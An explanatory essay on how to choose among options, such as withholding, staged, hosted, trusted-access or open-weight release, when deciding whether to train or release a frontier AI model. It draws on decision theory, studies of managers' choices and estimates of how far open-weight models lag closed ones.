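# Which Options to Compare When Deciding Whether to Train or Release a Frontier AI Model

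## What is being decided, and what counts as an option?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, able to write, program, analyse images and do much else, whose abilities match or exceed those of the most capable models of its day. Its developer has to decide whether to train it, whether to let outsiders use it, in what form, and on what terms. These choices can easily be reduced to a go/no-go framing, in which people accept or reject a single proposed action, such as releasing the model. In a decision analysis, people instead compare several courses of action, called the option set. They can only recommend something in that set, so the choice of options matters as much as the later estimates of risk and benefit.

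A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, people who download a model's weights can study, modify and share them, and run the model on their own machines. A company that wants to prevent this offers hosted access instead. It keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. If a company publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model has open weights. In both cases the company usually adds safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance that the model causes harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers that detect misuse, or vetting users.

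Legislators need a more precise definition than "most capable". California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a type of foundation model, meaning one with a broad training data set, general output and a wide range of possible tasks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk once training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes this computing threshold as a proxy for capability.

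### The decisions in a model's life

During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, a model learns general knowledge from enormous quantities of data. Developers then refine it in post-training, alternating between further training and tests. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the decision to start is expensive. After each test result, developers decide again whether to continue, change course, or stop.

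A company can use a finished model internally before anyone outside sees it. Bengio and colleagues count such internal use as deployment, but *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines "deploy" in terms of making a frontier model available to a third party, which leaves a company's own use outside that clause. California's statute, as published by the legal site CounselStack, lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately in its definition of catastrophic risk. A board that asks only whether to deploy, in the bill's sense, skips the question of whether staff should already be using the model. Storage also belongs on California's list because a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards.

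After a company releases a model, meaning that people outside the company can use it, there are usually further decisions about whether to widen or withdraw access. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 through a hosted page, then widened access seven months later by moving to an API (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Meta released its language model Galactica with a public demonstration but took the demonstration down within three days, after members of the public pointed to risks such as disinformation.

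Each of these decisions changes which options remain. A company that hosts a model can publish the weights later, but once it has published them it cannot go back to hosting alone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight releases. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value, and it belongs in the comparison along with the more visible advantages and disadvantages.

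### Options, states and expected value

A decision analysis has a few standard parts. The options are the actions that the decision maker could take. The states are uncertain facts about the world: for a frontier model, whether attackers will find a way round the safeguards, say, or whether a rival will publish something similar next month. Each pair of option and state leads to an outcome, and the analyst gives each state a probability and each outcome a value. The expected value of an option *a* is then the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability:

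EV(*a*) = Σ p(*s* | *a*) × v(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*.

The probabilities carry the condition "given *a*" because the choice can itself shift them. Publishing a model may change how likely an attack is.

Suppose a family must choose between the garden and a hall for a party, with a 40% chance of rain. They rate the garden at 100 if it is dry and 10 if it is wet, and the hall at 60 either way. The garden's expected rating is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, slightly higher than the hall's.

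Now suppose the family could also use the neighbours' marquee. They rate a party under it at 85 in dry weather and 70 in wet, an expected value of 79. The marquee beats the hall in either weather, so the hall is a dominated option, meaning that another option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The family can rule out the hall without a forecast. The open garden is still the best place on a dry day, so no option dominates it, but the marquee has a higher expected value. A 40% chance of a soaked party was worth risking when the hall was the only alternative. With the marquee available, that risk is no longer worth taking, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

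Nobody has a forecast for a frontier model as good as the family's. Bengio and colleagues say that estimating how a release changes downstream risk is complex and context-dependent. An analyst also needs a baseline, the expected outcome if the model were not released, because rival models and older tools exist either way. The estimates still help an analyst find which assumption a recommendation depends on, but making them more accurate won't add an option that nobody listed.

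### Acceptable options, not acceptable risks

The party is a small example of an argument that Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) made to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*. The agency was trying to set an overall level of safety for nuclear power plants, and they told it that no such level could serve every purpose. The book *Acceptable risk* followed in 1981.

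The report treats a question about acceptable risk as a decision problem, which "require[s] a choice between alternatives". What people choose depends on the available alternatives, their values, and their beliefs about the facts. If any of these changes, people may choose a different option with a different amount of risk. The report therefore concludes that "no single all-purpose number" expresses the risk a society accepts. It adds that the controlling factor in many such decisions is how the problem is defined, including which options and consequences to consider, and that disputes over definitions underlie some of the most rancorous political debates.

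Fischhoff (1994) writes in *Acceptable Risk* that in everyday life "people do not accept or reject risks in isolation"; they choose courses of action whose consequences may include risks. The article gives the example of a driver who accepts the danger of the road to reach a destination. The same driver may accept more danger to pass a slow car, or reduce the danger by delaying the trip home until well after the bars have closed, if waiting is little trouble. None of these levels of risk is acceptable in an absolute sense, and Fischhoff suggests that the phrase "acceptable level of risk" might best be avoided.

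He grants that fixed limits have advantages. Engineers get a clear target. Regulators settle the hard questions of value once, when they set the standard, so technical staff can check compliance without making a political decision in every case. AI developers have similar reasons for writing safety frameworks, which commit them to specified measures when a model reaches a threshold. But a limit on risk alone doesn't account for benefits or alternatives. When the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the standards of government and independent bodies, it found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases, and it listed the risks and advantages of any alternatives among the relevant considerations.

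A weakness of this argument is that if the acceptable option is just the best one on the list, a poor enough list can make almost anything acceptable. "Tolerable" is a more accurate word for the better of only two options. Fischhoff notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive used it for risks that people accept until a more attractive trade-off can be found.

Some people will also hold that certain dangers are too great whatever the benefits. Toh and Jain propose a ceiling of this kind, above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access arrangement. Such a ceiling is compatible with comparing options, since it removes some from the list and the rest can still be compared. Setting the ceiling still requires a value judgement.

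Expected value also does not settle whose gains and losses count. In his 1994 article, Fischhoff rejects adding up costs and benefits across society, and proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member. The option with the largest total benefit could fail that test because a few people bear most of the danger. Analysts who agree that options should be compared may therefore still disagree about which one is best.

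### What goes into a release option

"Release" covers several decisions. Toh and Jain complain that the usual comparison between an API and published weights conflates two of them, how capable a system may become and who may obtain a given capability.

A company must first decide whether to open the model to everyone or gate it, which means selecting the people or organisations who may use it. It must also decide which parts those users receive. Solaiman distinguishes the model itself from the parts that help others judge its risks, such as training data and evaluation results, and from the parts that help others rebuild it, such as training code and settings. A company can publish some of these without the others. Meta's Llama models came with code for running them but none for training them, and under a restrictive licence, which is why Bengio and colleagues call such models open-weight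 and not open source.

A developer can offer different capabilities with the same model weights. An API may only answer requests, or it may also let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). The developer can also block some subjects for the public but allow them for a vetted laboratory.

Options also differ in their timing and conditions. A developer can release a model on a set date or wait for a test result, and can make access depend on proof of identity, a licence or usage logging.

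Finally, options differ in whether they can be undone. Toh and Jain list what a company can do while it hosts its model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. It can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded. Websites that host weights can remove the files, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere.

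If each of these six choices (users, parts, capabilities, timing, conditions, reversibility) had only three settings, there would be 3^6 = 729 combinations. Many are impossible, such as letting people download the model and later revoking their copies. Others are sensible but easy to miss. For example, a company might host its model for everyone with detailed virology blocked, give screened laboratories the full version for six months, and then review both arrangements. Treating the decision as "yes" or "no" hides these differences, because "yes" could mean many of these combinations.

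### From a gradient of release to conditions of access

Solaiman's gradient, the best-known early attempt to order the possibilities, draws on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and has six levels, from fully closed to fully open. In a fully closed release, outsiders cannot access any part of the system, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher. The second level is gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while studying possible harms. The next two levels are hosted access, as with the image generator Midjourney, and cloud or API access, as with the original GPT-3. A downloadable release includes the weights but not every other component, while a fully open release includes them all, as with the BigScience research community's model BLOOM. More open releases make outside audits and research easier but make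 misuse harder to control.

The gradient did a lot to get people past "open or closed", but it lists staged release as a level even though staging is a sequence of releases over time. The other levels are kinds of access at which such a sequence might end. Solaiman remarks that by 2023 GPT-2 might count as downloadable. The newer seven-level table from Bengio and colleagues leaves out staging and splits API access by whether users can fine-tune. A staged release may also not go as planned. Stability AI meant to host its image model Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. An analyst who lists a staged or gated option should include a leak among the possible states of the world.

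Two releases at the same level can have quite different effects. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by separating release, which makes a component available, from access, which is what people need to use it. It divides access into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware and money. Technical usability covers interfaces, fine-tuning tools and the skill a user must have. Utility covers what the system is good for once it runs, including its languages, the length of text it can take, and its documentation.

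Their figures from early 2025 show why resourcing matters. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision, with the longest input it allows, took 12 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $300,000, not including servers. A compressed version needed eight chips, which cost about $200,000. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had closed weights but was much easier for a student to use, at $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output.

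That expense should not count as a safeguard, because people can rent chips by the hour, outside companies sold API access to the same Llama model for a few dollars per million tokens, and small models distilled from a larger one (trained to imitate its output) could run on a personal computer. Closing the weights doesn't keep unskilled people out either. Solaiman and colleagues observe that a simple interface makes models with open or closed weights more accessible to malicious users with little technical knowledge. Supporting more languages also brings in new users, and it may bring in attackers in places where few people are equipped to monitor misuse. The description of each option should therefore include roughly how many people could use the model, at what cost and with what help, as well as whether the weights are public.

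The table lists the main alternatives for one frontier model. Several can be combined, and a withheld or delayed model may still be in use inside the company.

| Option | Definition |
|---|---|
| Not training, or stopping | The company does not begin the training run, or ends it before the model is complete. |
| Training a different model | The company changes the size, data or intended abilities of the model before or during training. |
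| Withhold | The company decides not to release the model outside, with no planned date or condition for release. |
| Delay | The company postpones release for a set time or until it has learned something. |
| Conditional release | The company commits to release once stated safeguards or test results are in place, and not before. |
| Hosted access | People use the model through an app or API while it runs on the developer's or a partner's servers. |
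| Staged release | The company releases in steps, by model size, user group or openness, with time to learn between steps. |
| Structured access | Chosen users can do specified things with the model under controls, without holding a copy. |
| Trusted access | Vetted users get, through structured access, capabilities that the company blocks for the public. |
| Capability-limited variant | The company releases a version in which it has removed, weakened or blocked some dangerous abilities. |
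| Open weights | The company publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. |

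## How does a yes-or-no question bias the result?

A company can have all eleven kinds of option in that table and still ask its board only whether to release the model. How much it loses by asking such a narrow question depends on the numbers, so here is an example. The figures are invented, the units are arbitrary, and only the differences between options matter.

### A worked example with invented figures

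Suppose a company has trained a model that is dangerous with probability *p*, meaning that some users could do serious harm with it. Releasing it now, to everyone, through an API would bring a benefit of 100 and, if the model is dangerous, harm of 800. Withholding it would bring neither.

If the company starts with vetted users instead, some of the benefit comes later or not at all, which lowers it to 90, but a dangerous model does less harm, 300. A capability-limited variant has a benefit of 85 and a possible harm of 200. Open weights have the largest benefit, 130, because anyone can adapt the model. They also have by far the largest possible harm, 2,000, because the company can never take the model back. For each of these options,

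expected value = benefit − *p* × harm.

The company could also test the model first and release it to everyone only if it passes, which is a form of conditional release. Waiting for the results cuts the benefit to 80. If the test is perfect, the company never releases a dangerous model, so it gains 80 when the model is safe and nothing when it is dangerous. The expected value is then 80 × (1 − *p*).

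| Option | Benefit | Harm if dangerous | Expected value at *p* = 0.10 | Expected value at *p* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 800 | 20 | −20 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted users first | 90 | 300 | 60 | 45 |
| Limited variant | 85 | 200 | 65 | 55 |
| Open weights | 130 | 2,000 | −70 | −170 |
| Testing first, perfect test | 80 if the model passes | 0 | 72 | 68 |
| Testing first, test misses 30% of dangerous models | 80 if the model passes | 800 if the test misses the danger | 50.4 | 35.6 |

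At *p* = 0.10, a board that considers only release and withholding compares 20 with 0 and correctly approves the better of the two. But testing first with a perfect test is worth 72, which is 52 more than release. If the company's researchers raise their estimate to 15%, release is worth −20, and the same reasoning leads the board to vote no. It gets 0, although testing first is worth 68. Because the yes-or-no question leaves out testing, an increase of only five percentage points in the estimate takes the board from too permissive to too restrictive.

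The vote switches between release and withholding at *p* = 0.125, where both are worth 0. The loss is also largest there, because testing first is worth 70. So a board that finds release and withholding evenly balanced has the most to gain from looking for a third option. It is also likely to spend its time arguing about whether *p* is nearer 10% or 15%. With the full list and a perfect test, that argument would not affect the choice, because testing first is best at any probability above about 4.5%.

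With these figures, releasing now, which is the proposal the board was voting on, is never the best option, whatever the value of *p*. Open weights have the highest expected value if *p* is below about 2.4%, starting with vetted users is best between 2.4% and about 4.5%, and testing first is best above that. Testing first also dominates withholding because the test is perfect. It yields 80 if the model is safe and does no worse than withholding if the model is dangerous.

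No real test is perfect, though. If the test misses 30% of dangerous models, the company sometimes releases one, with a benefit of 80 and harm of 800, a net loss of 720. The expected value of testing first becomes

80 × (1 − *p*) − 0.3 × *p* × 720.

At *p* = 0.10 this is 72 − 21.6 = 50.4, which is less than the 65 for the limited variant and the 60 for starting with vetted users. At that probability, testing first is worth more than the limited variant only if the test misses fewer than about one dangerous model in ten. The miss rate may therefore matter more than *p*, but a board that votes only on immediate release has no reason to ask about it. Withholding is also no longer dominated, because with the flawed test every form of release has a negative value if *p* is above 42.5%.

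The example is simplified, with only two states, dangerous and safe, and one harm figure per option. Setting withholding at zero assumes that nothing good or bad happens if the model is withheld. Expected value treats a 1% chance of losing 2,000 as equal to a certain loss of 20, which many people would reject when the loss is a catastrophe. Some of the rankings are also fragile. If the limited variant's possible harm is 250 instead of 200, it ties with releasing to vetted users first at *p* = 0.10.

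### Three separate errors

The most obvious error is leaving out the best option. Even if the board learned that *p* was exactly 10%, release would still be worth 20 and the board would still not be considering testing first.

A board can also easily mistake a proposal that beats doing nothing for the best proposal. At *p* = 0.10, with the perfect test, four of the six options are worth more than zero, so a positive value hardly narrows the choice. The outcome then depends on which proposal reaches the board first. If an engineer had proposed the limited variant, the board would have approved it and gained 65. The company would have been more than three times better off because a different proposal was on the agenda, even though the board's beliefs and values were the same.

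The third error is to lump reversible and irreversible releases together as "go". In the example, hosted release to everyone is worth having if *p* is below 12.5%, but open weights are worth having only if it is below 6.5%. If the board approves "release" at 10% because hosted release is worth 20, and the staff take this as permission to publish the weights, the company has chosen an option worth −70. A board member who imagines open weights could also make the opposite mistake and vote against a hosted release that the company could have withdrawn.

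Being able to withdraw a model can be worth a lot. Suppose the company could notice misuse of its hosted model and cut off access in time to prevent half of the harm. If we ignore the benefit lost after the cutoff, releasing the hosted model now would be worth 100 − 0.10 × 400 = 60 at *p* = 0.10. Releasing open weights would still be worth −70, because the company could not cut off access.

A vote of "no" can be just as unclear. One member may vote against release because the tests are unfinished, another because the model should go to hospitals first, and a third because nobody should ever have it. The minutes record three votes against but not the reasons, so the staff don't know what they would have to change.

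The way a question is posed may also affect what people want. Fischhoff and colleagues, in work for the U.S. nuclear regulator, concluded that people often lack settled preferences on complex, novel questions of value, and that subtle aspects of how a question is posed may greatly influence the values they express. If so, the board's answer to "release or not?" may be a poor guide to what its members would have wanted if they had seen the full list of options.

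### What happened in organisations that considered one option

The arithmetic shows that a short list of options can lead to a worse decision. Researchers have studied whether managers and students actually consider too few options and do worse as a result, but none of the studies described here tested AI developers.

The largest body of evidence comes from Paul Nutt, a professor at Ohio State University who spent two decades collecting real decisions. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) draws on 356 decisions by senior managers in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, including hospitals, government agencies and companies such as McDonald's and General Motors. Nutt interviewed the main participants, including the person responsible, classified the tactics they had used, and followed each decision for two years. About half of the decisions failed.

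Managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20% of these decisions. When they did, the success rate was 70%, compared with 56% otherwise. Nutt thinks having several options helps because managers can combine the best features of each and compare a favoured plan with something else.

One of Nutt's cases shows how a single proposal can keep decision-makers from considering alternatives. During an energy crisis, another firm offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence to sell a solar heat pump if it developed one of the pump's parts, a heat wheel. The manufacturer spent eight years looking for a material that would make the wheel work and never found one. The chief executive did not consider a pump without the wheel or another way to heat and cool homes efficiently, and dropped the project only when energy prices fell. Nutt observes that nobody asked broader questions, such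 as how to increase sales, and that subordinates were reluctant to report that the idea was failing.

His more detailed figures show the same pattern, but the groups are small. Of 25 decisions in which managers copied a practice from one organisation, 59% lasted two years, compared with 71% of 21 decisions in which they combined practices from several. When managers searched repeatedly among vendors and consultants, learning from each round, all nine decisions lasted. Nutt's earlier study of 168 decisions, *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* (1993), found that managers often imposed a fully developed solution and that this seldom succeeded.

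Chip and Dan Heath popularized this work in their book *Decisive*. According to a summary by Davies, they say the study of 168 decisions found that "whether or not" decisions failed 52% of the time, compared with 32% for decisions with two or more alternatives. The gap is 20 percentage points, compared with 14 in the larger set of 356 decisions.

All of this evidence is correlational. Managers with enough time, good staff and willing colleagues can explore more options, and they would probably also find it easier to carry out whatever they chose. Nutt reports that managers take shortcuts when they feel under time pressure, and that pressure could cause a failure even if the short list did not. The managers who developed several options may also have used other tactics that he links with success, such as setting objectives or involving the people affected. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore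 have nothing to do with the number of options.

Nutt's measure of success is also a problem when applied to AI. He counted a decision as successful mainly if the organisation put it to use and kept using it. By that standard, a model release would be a success if customers were still using the model two years later, whatever harm some of them had done with it, and a failure if the company had sensibly withdrawn the model because it was dangerous.

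The most dramatic claim comes from Chip Heath's *Making great decisions* (2015). It appears to describe the study of top managers in Gemunden and Hauschildt's *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions* (1985). In Heath's account, leaders at a medium-sized technology firm looked back at decisions they had made ten years earlier and judged how many had turned out really well. The percentage that had was six times higher when the leaders had considered two alternatives rather than one.

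A ratio like this can mislead without the percentages behind it, since a rise from 1% to 6% and a rise from 15% to 90% are both sixfold. The leaders were also judging their own decisions, all at a single firm. Easier problems may have both offered more alternatives and turned out better. The study also doesn't show that ever longer lists are better, and it supports adding a second option to a single proposal more than adding a tenth to a list of nine. The blogger nishio, in *Quantity of choices and quality of decision making*, points out that only four of the decisions had four options, too few for a statistical judgement, and that all four concerned highly complex problems.

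### Experiments on the options people overlook

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can change how they present a choice and keep everything else the same. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues did this with purchases in *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009). An opportunity cost is what a person gives up by choosing one thing over another, such as the meal they could have bought with the money they spent on a film. Economists often assume that buyers consider these costs.

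In one experiment, researchers asked 150 students to imagine they could buy a film on DVD for $14.99. Half chose between buying it and not buying it. The others chose between buying it and keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. The two wordings mean the same thing, but 75% of the first group chose to buy, compared with 55% of the second. In another experiment, 88 students used real money to choose between a $10 mug and a $3.99 one. When the description of the cheaper mug mentioned the $6.01 they would have left over, the share who chose it rose from 40% to 60%.

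The effect persisted when people thought carefully before choosing. The researchers asked some of a group of 235 Yale students to list the advantages and disadvantages of two stereos before choosing one. Among these students, a reminder that the cheaper stereo would leave them $300 raised the share who chose it from 70% to 86%, similar to the rise among students who made no lists (66% to 87%). Without the reminder, only 13% of the list-makers mentioned other uses for the money. A board could therefore read a long memo on the pros and cons of release and still not think about what else the company could do.

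Like "not buy", "do not release" names no alternative, so people may overlook the options it leaves open, such as a delay, a trial with vetted users or a limited variant. Frederick and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that resembles the release decision more closely. Participants had to decide whether to do something, such as see a film in a foreign city, and could ask questions first. Nearly all their questions were about the film, and hardly any were about what else they could do there.

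Frederick and colleagues assigned people to the wordings at random, so they can say that the wording caused the difference. They are much less sure that the reminder led to better choices, because it pushed people towards cheaper goods and people rarely regret paying for quality, though they add that a lack of regret doesn't prove a purchase was wise. The effect also varied between people. The reminder raised the cheaper stereo's share from 41% to 87% among self-described spendthrifts, but tightwads already tended to choose it, and their increase from 65% to 80% was not statistically reliable. The researchers expect people with tight budgets to neglect alternatives less, because each purchase clearly rules out another. An AI company that must divide a fixed number of chips between serving customers and training its next model may be in a similar position with its chips.

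Other experiments looked at whether people can produce a good list of options when asked. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reports on work at the University of Oklahoma for the U.S. Office of Naval Research. Students played representatives on a committee dealing with the university's parking shortage. They had unlimited time and wrote down every solution they could think of.

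The typical student listed about 11 actions, of which two or three were good enough to be serious candidates. When the researchers pooled everyone's ideas and had other people rate them, they found 25 that met the same standard. Nearly two-thirds of the students proposed a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was covering heavily. Only about 7% proposed the highest-rated idea, better public transport.

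In a follow-up, the researchers offered students up to a dollar for each good idea, but these students did about as well as those who weren't offered the money. Students also thought their lists were nearly complete, typically guessing that they had missed about three good solutions when they had missed more than 20. Gettys calls this being "fat and happy", and suggests that the same failure of memory causes both problems, since people who can't recall an option also can't notice that it is missing.

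The students often had the knowledge they needed. After they said they had run out of ideas, the researchers gave some of them a general strategy, such as finding more parking without building more spaces. These students thought of an average of 1.7 more broad categories of solution, compared with 0.5 for students given a specific example, such as painting the lines closer together. Gettys concludes that students had defined the problem too narrowly. By analogy, a board might gain more from being asked "How could people get most of the benefit with less of the danger?" than from hearing about one more way to release a model.

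Comparing each person's list with a pooled list is a hard test, because the pooled list combines everybody's best ideas. Before the hints, students had found three or four of the six broad categories, but only seven or eight of the 40 more specific actions within them. AI companies can also draw on several lists of release options that researchers have published. But a company may know about trusted access and still leave it out of the question it puts to its board.

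Company staff may also be better at thinking of options than undergraduates. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good students. They produced an average of 26 distinct actions each, about twice as many as undergraduates had produced for the parking problem. The graduate students had a different problem, though, and they were prompted to continue when they stopped and had at least a week to think of more. But in a second experiment, on a subject outside their field, they again did much better than undergraduates.

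The graduate students also scored about twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. Engelmann and Gettys think this explains the result better than expertise does, though they don't settle what effect expertise has. They report that in related studies, experienced car mechanics and curriculum advisers did nearly as badly as novices at listing possible explanations. Technical knowledge of AI may therefore not be enough to make someone good at thinking of ways to release it.

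### The case for yes-or-no rules

People who know all this can still have good reasons to prefer a yes-or-no rule. Suppose a company commits, a year before training ends, to release no model that fails a certain test. Staff can apply the rule without weighing benefits against harms, which is the advantage Fischhoff saw in fixed safety standards. Outsiders can check compliance by looking at the test result and whether the company released the model. To check the worked example, they would have to examine 11 estimates, not counting the zeros for withholding: five benefits, four harms, the probability of danger and the test's miss rate.

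It also helps that the company makes its promise early. Once it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and a rival has released something similar, its managers will badly want to launch. According to Davies's summary of *Decisive*, confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, grows when people have invested a lot of time or effort. The summary recommends "tripwires", conditions set in advance that force people to reconsider. The manufacturer of the solar heat pump needed other options, but a firm limit on time or money would also have saved it several years.

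A longer list also gives people more ways to rationalise a release. In the example, the limited variant is worth 65 at *p* = 0.10 because someone estimated its possible harm at 200. If users could easily restore the missing abilities and the true figure was 900, the variant would be worth −5. A manager determined to launch can propose a variant without disputing the failed test, describe its safeguards optimistically, and present the result as a compromise. On the original figures, the limited variant beats withholding until *p* reaches 42.5%, so a company that trusted those figures would nearly always find something to release.

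This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose a company has five bad options, each really worth −10, and its estimate for each is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. If it considers only one, that option has a 50% chance of looking worthwhile. If it considers all five, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks worthwhile is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. When people pick the highest of several uncertain estimates, they tend to pick one that is too high. None of the studies of managers and students measured this drawback of a longer list.

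These are strong arguments for ruling some options out in advance, but weaker arguments for comparing only two, because a rule can work like Toh and Jain's ceiling and leave the other options to compare. For example, a company might reject any option with a 5% or greater chance of causing harm above 500. At *p* = 0.10, that removes immediate release and open weights. Vetted users first and the limited variant remain because their possible harms are below 500. Testing first with the flawed test also remains, because there is only a 3% chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it. The company can then choose among options worth 65, 60, 50.4 and 0. People could still skew the estimates used in this rule, so a rule tied directly to a test result is less vulnerable to wishful thinking, though cruder.

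The company can also guard against overly optimistic estimates, without hiding options, by requiring a margin. In the example of the five bad options, no estimate can be higher than 10, so requiring an estimated value of at least 15 would reject them all. But the company would sometimes reject a good option too. For example, it would reject an option worth 30 if the estimate was 20 too low, because the option would appear to be worth only 10.

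A rule that stops one action also leaves open what to do next. In Davies's summary, a tripwire is meant to make people realise that they have a choice. The thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks could serve this purpose. If a company's only plan is not to release a model that fails a test, its staff will have to think of alternatives when they are under the most pressure, which the managers Nutt studied did not do well.

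A yes-or-no vote does little damage once people have compared the options. With the flawed test and *p* = 0.10, the board would vote on the limited variant, worth 65. If it voted no because it doubted the variant's safeguards, the staff could return with a plan to start with vetted users, worth 60, so the company would not be left with nothing.

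## What happens if the model is not released?

If the company withheld its model, people would keep using older models, rivals would keep training new ones, and attackers would keep using the tools they already had. The company needs to estimate all this, the baseline, before it can say what its own release would add. The board in the worked example instead counted withholding as zero, as if nothing else would change.

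### What withholding costs

Users lose whatever the new model would have done for them. A doctor or programmer keeps using an older model that makes more mistakes, or switches to a competitor's model. Some of these users defend computer systems. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during a breach.

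Attackers can use other models even if a developer withholds its own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an October 2026 test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Software makers may need a better model than the attackers have, and they can't use one that is withheld.

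AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that, over time, keeping the best models closed forces businesses and public agencies to rely on a few firms for systems they can't inspect, adapt or run privately. Much of this argument counts against hosted access as well as withholding. The commentary also relies on the premise that the best models offer bad actors only negligible advantages. That premise has become harder to defend since April 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

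### Measuring what a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. If a library book and three downloadable models explain a dangerous procedure equally well, a fourth model that explains it adds little risk. For open models, the argument goes back to Kapoor and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), says that analysts must measure an open model's risk against its substitutes.

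The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the government's standards agency, NIST, turned the idea into voluntary guidance for developers in its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Under the guidance, developers first describe who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, and where the model would help. They then choose the comparison, which includes "proxy models" (deployed models with similar abilities), other tools the attacker already has, and barriers that no model removes, such as the difficulty of getting materials.

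The next step is an uplift study, in which novices attempt a harmless task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one, some with the new model and some without it. Suppose that 5% succeed with a search engine, 12% with a search engine and the best open-weight model, and 20% with the new model. The new model adds 15 percentage points if the baseline is the search engine alone, but only 8 if the baseline includes the open-weight model. A company that wants to launch has a reason to prefer the second baseline. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that shared baselines are often difficult to establish.

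Zhang also describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical know-how for biological work before publishing its weights in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and other open-weight models, such as DeepSeek R1-0528, did about as well. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was behind the closed frontier, including its own GPT-5, which it launched two days later. But a hosted model is a poor substitute for a downloadable one for an attacker, because OpenAI can monitor its use and cut off access, so the comparison with other open-weight models is the stronger argument for release.

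The final step is to forecast how long the gap will last. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to update their estimates as surrounding conditions change, but a company deciding today needs a forecast. If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in four months, the 8-percentage-point gap will last about four months.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Recent estimates put the general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at three to five months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the current best open-weight model's score. As of 3 December 2026, that was 93 days earlier for the leader, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days earlier for the best American one, Amazon Ergo. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January,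 and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months.

The lag between closed and open-weight models appears to be longer in cyber security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports tests of models on 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the network attack it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber abilities.

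These figures depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers train on material resembling the public questions. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That put it ahead of two leading American closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A company worried about one kind of attack should therefore use the lag for that skill. It should also compare prices, because an open-weight model can add risk by making attacks cheaper, even when it adds no new ability. AISI estimated that one run of the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with comparable closed models.

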